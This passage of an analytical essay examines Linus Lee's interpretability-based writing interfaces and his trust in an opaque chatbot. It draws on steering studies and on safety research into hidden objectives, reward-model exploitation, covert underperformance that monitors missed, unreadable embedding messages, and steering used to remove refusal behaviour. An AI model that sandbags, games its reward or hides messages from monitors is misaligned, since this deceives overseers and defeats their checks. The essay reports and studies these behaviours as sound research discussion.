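Prompting was easily the best method for steering, but the detection results matter more for Lee's heatmaps and notebook. The SAE features did badly at detection only when the researchers relied on the features' labels. When they chose features by testing them on examples marked for the concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the problem was therefore in the labels, which a user of the notebook would rely on. Even the higher score is not very impressive, since a simple classifier that counts words got 0.914, although that classifier probably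 benefited because a language model wrote the test passages and tends to repeat itself. The difference between averages did best, but it requires someone to name the concept and supply examples first, which is the limitation Lee adopted SAEs to avoid.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought this result was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using the tags people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. These features steered about as well as LoRA on the same benchmark, but still not as well as prompting. They were well-chosen features, and a user browsing a whole dictionary would find many worse ones. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

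In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found one reason for the gap. A prompt changes the model's state strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. They trained a steering method to imitate what prompts do, and it compared favourably with prompting. But the method learns from prompts, so it's less useful for Lee's purpose of reaching ideas that people can't put into words.

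In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how specific the target was. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choices, and an exact one to include the word "self-authored". The table gives their results for personality traits on the larger Gemma model, using a similar scale with a maximum of 4.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
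|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference between averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Across all the targets on this model, prompting averaged 3.10 and the best steering method 2.56. For personality, however, steering fell behind only when the target was exact wording. For sentiment and language features, steering roughly matched prompting on broad aims and fell behind at the middle level. Xu and colleagues didn't include SAE features, so this is evidence about sliders in general. It fits Lee's impression that simple addition works best for broad changes of voice or topic. It is also fairly good news for a tone slider, since someone who wants a particular word can type it.

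Lee's claim about combining features has less support. His evidence was a few edits, including the sentence that mixed shipwrecks with cake decorations. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two steering vectors at once weakened the traits by at least 15% with every method tried. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and often one trait dominated the other. *SYNC* (2026) describes mixed results in earlier research, including one method that combined vectors successfully but was tested only on pairs. Prompts with several instructions can also fail, so a proper test of Lee's claim would compare combining two features with giving two instructions on the same model.

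### What others have built

The closest thing to Lee's direct manipulation is Paint With Ember, an image tool that the interpretability company Goodfire released in 2025. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains how it works. The image model divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and an SAE finds the features active in each patch. A user who paints a dragon onto the canvas sets the strength of the dragon concept in those patches, and dragging the dragon moves those strengths to other patches.

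Goodfire ran into the problem Lee had predicted, that nobody can work with so many concepts. A single image activates hundreds of features, so the tool groups features that occur together into a few larger concepts, usually three to eight per image. Grouping also improved the images. Painting with a group of features for a cat's head produced a cat, while painting with only the strongest feature in the group produced a strange creature. Users can still open a group and adjust it, for instance to turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails.

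Some of the tool's features encode positions, such as the corners of an image, and their labels and preview pictures are often misleading. Goodfire says user testing led it to limit text prompts to style, but gives no figures.

Goodfire has also steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it was running. In Latent Space's 2026 interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's Mark Bissell asks the model to find a bug in some code. Partway through, he turns up feature 43205, and the model starts writing in Gen Z slang while continuing to use its tools. This shows that live steering is possible at that scale, but it's a single demonstration, and a one-line prompt could make the same change. Bissell's colleague Myra Deng said that Goodfire's first steering product had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning, and that it was still unclear what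 the eventual product would be.

Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, is further along and resembles Lee's heatmap more than his sliders. The system uses a model's internal states to mark private information in customers' messages, so that Rakuten can remove it before passing the messages on. Deng told Latent Space that SAE features worked well there because the training data was noisy, and that simpler classifiers trained on the raw internal states had often done better when the data was good.

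Lee reported no user tests of his designs, but Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested a similar idea with 16 people in *DimSteer*. For each writing task, their system generates 30 drafts, finds the directions in which the model's internal states vary most, labels them and offers up to three as sliders. It avoids the problem of too many concepts by showing only those that matter for the current task, and it doesn't use an SAE.

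Each participant revised five texts with sliders and the same five by prompting. With sliders, the median rating for mental demand fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale, and the average time per text fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. Participants felt equally successful with both methods. Fifteen of the 16 indicated that they would not have thought of these changes while writing a prompt. One wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but couldn't describe how, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance". This is good evidence for Lee's view that people can recognise and use a concept they would struggle to put into words.

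The sliders were less precise than Lee hoped. Participants were lukewarm on whether a slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5. Each adjustment also took about 15 seconds to appear, whereas Lee wanted an immediate response. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants which interface they would rather use for their own writing, and the answers split eight to eight. Those who preferred prompting liked being able to say exactly what they wanted. Several participants asked for both together, which was possible in the full system but not in the study.

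It's also unclear how much using the model's internals improved the sliders. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the slider labels with ones a chatbot had suggested for the same tasks. They preferred the labels from the model's internals in 21 of 32 comparisons and found more unexpected but useful ideas in them, but they judged only the labels and didn't use the sliders. In the main study, both interfaces ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, so the sliders might save less time if the people writing prompts had a much stronger model.

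## Trust, delegation and what the argument leaves out about risk

A writer who moves a slider can read the result and undo the change. Lee has also written about systems that take many steps while nobody watches, and he gives very different reasons for trusting them in his two main notes on the subject.

### Readable parts and an opaque chatbot

Lee describes a trade-off in the earlier note, "Composable reasoning" (*Updates on 2023/1/11*, 2023). Neural networks usually perform best when engineers train the whole system at once towards a single objective, but the features that form inside such a system aren't meant for people to read. Engineers who connect several of these systems therefore can't predict the behaviour of the whole as reliably as they can with ordinary software, where each part has a defined job.

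His example was Tesla's driving software, which he described as hundreds of subsystems trained partly independently for jobs such as locating pedestrians or finding the drivable part of the road. If the car misjudges a junction, an engineer can check which part failed. Lee thought this design might perform worse wherever one part has to pass ambiguity on to the next. For instance, a detector that outputs only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" can't indicate that the case was uncertain.

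Lee thought language models were a notable exception. When a model writes out its intermediate steps, people can read them, and on many tasks the model also does better than when it answers directly. A developer can chain several such steps and inspect the text that passes between them. Lee ended the note by asking how people could likewise read a model's internal features and then use them for control, a question he tried to answer with Prism.

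A model's readable steps help only if its answer depends on them, because the model might reach an answer one way and write down another. Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that he thinks human brains similarly act first and then build a story about why.

Sixteen months after the first note, Lee posted "Complete delegation" in *Updates on 2024/5/17* (2024). He had once thought chat was a primitive stage that richer interfaces would replace, but he now expected the two to coexist and improve together. He had also built a chatbot that he texted through iMessage. It answered his questions and edited his database without asking for approval.

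Lee deliberately made this chatbot "as opaque as possible". He couldn't see which commands it ran or what data it recorded, only the messages it sent him. The one safeguard was that the chatbot could add records but not delete or overwrite them. This prevented data loss, but not what he called "massive data chaos".

At first he checked the database by hand after every exchange, but he stopped after a few hours of use. He attributed his trust to the chatbot's "high task success rate". Delegating this way meant giving up any say in how it did the work or arranged the data. He suggested that this might be the right way to delegate to autonomous systems in the long term, and wrote that "you must believe in the big, messy blob".

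In the Cognitive Revolution interview, published a month earlier, he had given other developers quite different advice, telling them to read their logs and go through a hundred inputs and outputs by hand. Notion's engineers met every week to review bad outputs users had reported and work out which step had failed. He also preferred to give a model ten retrieved documents instead of 10,000, partly because ten are few enough for an engineer to find out why an answer was wrong. Another note in *Linus's stream* compares computers to a jet, which only reaches the wrong destination sooner if the pilot can't steer precisely.

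### Errands and creative work

Lee's distinction between instrumental and engaged uses of an interface resolves much of this conflict. Someone following turn-by-turn directions is using them instrumentally. They want to arrive, and would happily press a magic button that got them there. The button would be no use to someone engaged with a subway map, who may be picking out landmarks or learning how the city fits together. Lee explains the distinction in his interview in Dialectic's *Engineering for Aliveness* (2025), where he later discusses the difference between having agents work for you and using AI to get better at your own craft.

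He made a similar distinction in the Cognitive Revolution interview. A dishwasher takes agency away from its owner, which is fine because people don't want to choose the order in which plates get cleaned, but a writing tool should expand the writer's agency. Lee worried that companies weren't thinking enough about which kind of product they were making. He placed OpenAI closer to replacing people, and Runway, which makes AI video tools, closer to extending what they can express.

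On this view, the two notes are about different jobs. A good track record is enough for an errand, but people doing creative work need to see and handle the material, and Prism and the notebook are meant to let them do that.

Lee's essay on AI as a creative collaborator complicates the division. It contrasts AI tools, which do only what the user specifies, with AI collaborators, which use the same buttons as the user and offer ideas unasked. *Research* associates tools with precise control and interpretability, and collaborators with the flexibility of a human partner. So Lee also saw a place in creative work for a system whose internal workings the user never examines. His example of a collaborator was the grey text that Gmail suggests as someone types. The writer can see each suggestion and presses Tab to accept it, so a person still reviews the work.

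A bigger problem with using the distinction to decide when to trust a system is that it sorts tasks by how much people care about the process, not by how serious a mistake would be. Someone paying a supplier has no interest in the steps of a bank transfer, but cares a great deal whether the money reaches the right account. By Lee's test the transfer is an errand, and the payer would welcome the magic button. Yet a few hours of checking would be a poor basis for trusting a system with it.

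### What a good track record shows

Lee didn't give the number of tasks his chatbot had completed, so suppose it was 100, with no failures. If the chatbot fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A chatbot that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 37% chance of completing its first 100 without a failure. With a failure rate of 3%, the chance falls to about 5%, so 100 successes in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of successes, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure.

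At 20 requests a day, a 3% error rate would mean about four mistakes a week, which might be fine for reading notes but intolerable for medical appointments.

The calculation also covers only failures that the user notices. If Lee would notice one failure in ten, the perfect record puts an upper bound of 3% on the rate of failures he notices and about 30% on the rate of all failures. This matters for his chatbot because he stopped looking at the database. Lee wrote that he cared only about "the I/O", meaning what went in and what came out. If the chatbot stored a wrong phone number and later repeated it, the answer would look normal, and he wouldn't discover the error until he dialed the number.

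The bound also doesn't apply to tasks unlike those already tried. A hundred correct notes about books are weak evidence that the first request to reschedule a flight will go well. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the record has to start over.

The append-only rule may justify Lee's trust better than the success rate does. It preserves the earlier records, which limits the damage from any mistake, including the ones he never notices. But many of the tasks people would most like to delegate, such as sending email, can't be undone by keeping earlier records.

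All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. That was probably a safe assumption for Lee's chatbot, which had no obvious way of detecting that he looked at the database himself. It is less safe for more capable models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

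### Interpretability for safety

This possibility is a major reason safety researchers want to look inside models. If a model can detect that it is being tested, good behaviour on the test doesn't rule out a goal that it would pursue elsewhere. Researchers would like to use the model's internal state to check whether it has such a goal, or whether it is giving users information it represents as false.

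Auditing a model for deception requires a more complete set of features than Lee's tools need. A writer with 500 useful sliders loses little if the SAE missed another 500. But SAEs are known to leave features out, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude much without good reason to think the SAE would have found one.

One way to test an auditing method is to plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether people can find it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's goal was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that rates a language model's answers during training, by exploiting that system's flaws. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It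 also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, much like Lee with his chatbot, and it failed. The result supports examining more than a model's replies. But the successful teams had the training data too, so their success doesn't show what they could have found from the internals alone. A goal that arose by accident might also be harder to find than one researchers had put there.

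Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a more discouraging result on a simpler task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training set. It took a combination of about 20 SAE features to fit the training examples well, and although that combination also worked on similar prompts, it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal numbers also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had probably lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

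The two studies are compatible because they test different uses of features. A probe can detect only concepts that researchers have already named, whereas the auditing teams, like Lee with Prism, didn't know in advance what they would find. The DeepMind result is therefore stronger evidence against using features to detect known concepts than against using them to explore.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, will show with high reliability that an advanced model isn't deceiving people. The tools make errors, and researchers can't be sure they have found everything that matters. He still thinks partial understanding is worth having, as one layer of defence among several and as a way to investigate strange behaviour.

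The Cognitive Revolution's host raised a related worry that AI systems might come to exchange embeddings instead of text, in messages nobody could read. Lee was more hopeful about this. He answered that the layers of a single model already pass information to each other in roughly this way, so methods for understanding one model should extend to several. He expected people to be able to read most of the concepts in such messages, and saw exchanging embeddings mainly as an efficient way to build more interesting systems.

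Earlier in the same conversation, he was less sure that the concepts would stay readable. He said the smallest vision models have features that make little sense to people, while somewhat larger ones have recognisable features such as a dog's ear or a car wheel. Still larger models might use higher-level concepts that don't match human ones, and he expected something similar in language models. He called this speculation. If he's right, the messages would become harder to read as the models sending them became more capable, which is when people would most want to read them.

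### Risks outside Lee's case

Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that the speed of AI's improvement was "interesting and scary", and that models still lacked the long-term planning that agents need. But he didn't discuss models that deceive their users or pursue goals of their own, either there or in the essays that set out his case for looking inside models. In his 2022 note on interface design as an alignment problem, he assumes that the machine isn't trying to mislead anyone.

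Lee also leaves out the misuse of steering. The arithmetic that makes a paragraph less formal would work just as well on a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, if someone found the direction for it. A library of downloadable styles would need a way to handle styles designed to turn off safeguards. His comparison with photo filters doesn't cover this risk, since applying a filter doesn't make a camera more dangerous.

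Misleading labels are a partial exception. Lee knew that Prism's labels could be wrong, since he pointed out that they describe only the strongest examples of a feature, though he didn't consider how a readable label affects the person using it. A researcher knows that she doesn't understand 2,048 unlabelled numbers, but if she sees a tidy chart called "escalating rhetoric", she may stop checking sooner than she should, as Lee did with his database.

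Lee hardly considers other people in the argument. Lee judged the chatbot by whether its outputs were "useful for me". But if it files a friend's address under the wrong name, the friend's parcel may go to the wrong place, even though the friend never agreed to the experiment. People who never agreed can also be affected when someone uses a style slider to write in their voice, or draws conclusions about them from a heatmap of their work.

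Lee's designs assume that the user already has access to a model's internals. He could build Prism because he had trained Contra himself. The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly sell text, and they would decide which features customers could see and change. Lee found a partial way around this for embeddings, which OpenAI does sell. He trained a linear adapter, a simple conversion between OpenAI's embeddings and his own model's, and could then begin to read OpenAI's embeddings using his model. That doesn't give him the internal states of a chat model. Lee has taken up the broader issue of how technology can concentrate or distribute power, which opens the Dialectic interview.

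Lee could reply that his goal is different, since he wants tools that expand what people can think and make. A poet with a slider for figurative language doesn't need proof that the model has no hidden goals, because she can read each line and decide whether to keep it. In "Radio City", one of his 2025 posts on thesephist, he describes the art at Rockefeller Center as a celebration of people using technology, and hopes for a revival of that attitude in computing. In another, "Wonder engines", he objects to treating AI mainly as a means of producing more, arguing that the most interesting advances come from discovering things nobody knew to look for. The forum post *Sculpted interaction* goes further and argues that the safety community gives interfaces too little attention, since most of its work concerns either the model or the rules for releasing it.

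This reply is good for the writing tools but weaker for the notebook, where mistakes are harder to notice. It doesn't cover "Complete delegation", because there Lee was recommending a way to work with autonomous systems in general, and their users won't be reading each line. To trust these systems, users would need evidence about the failures they don't see, or limits on how much harm a failure can do, such as the append-only rule.
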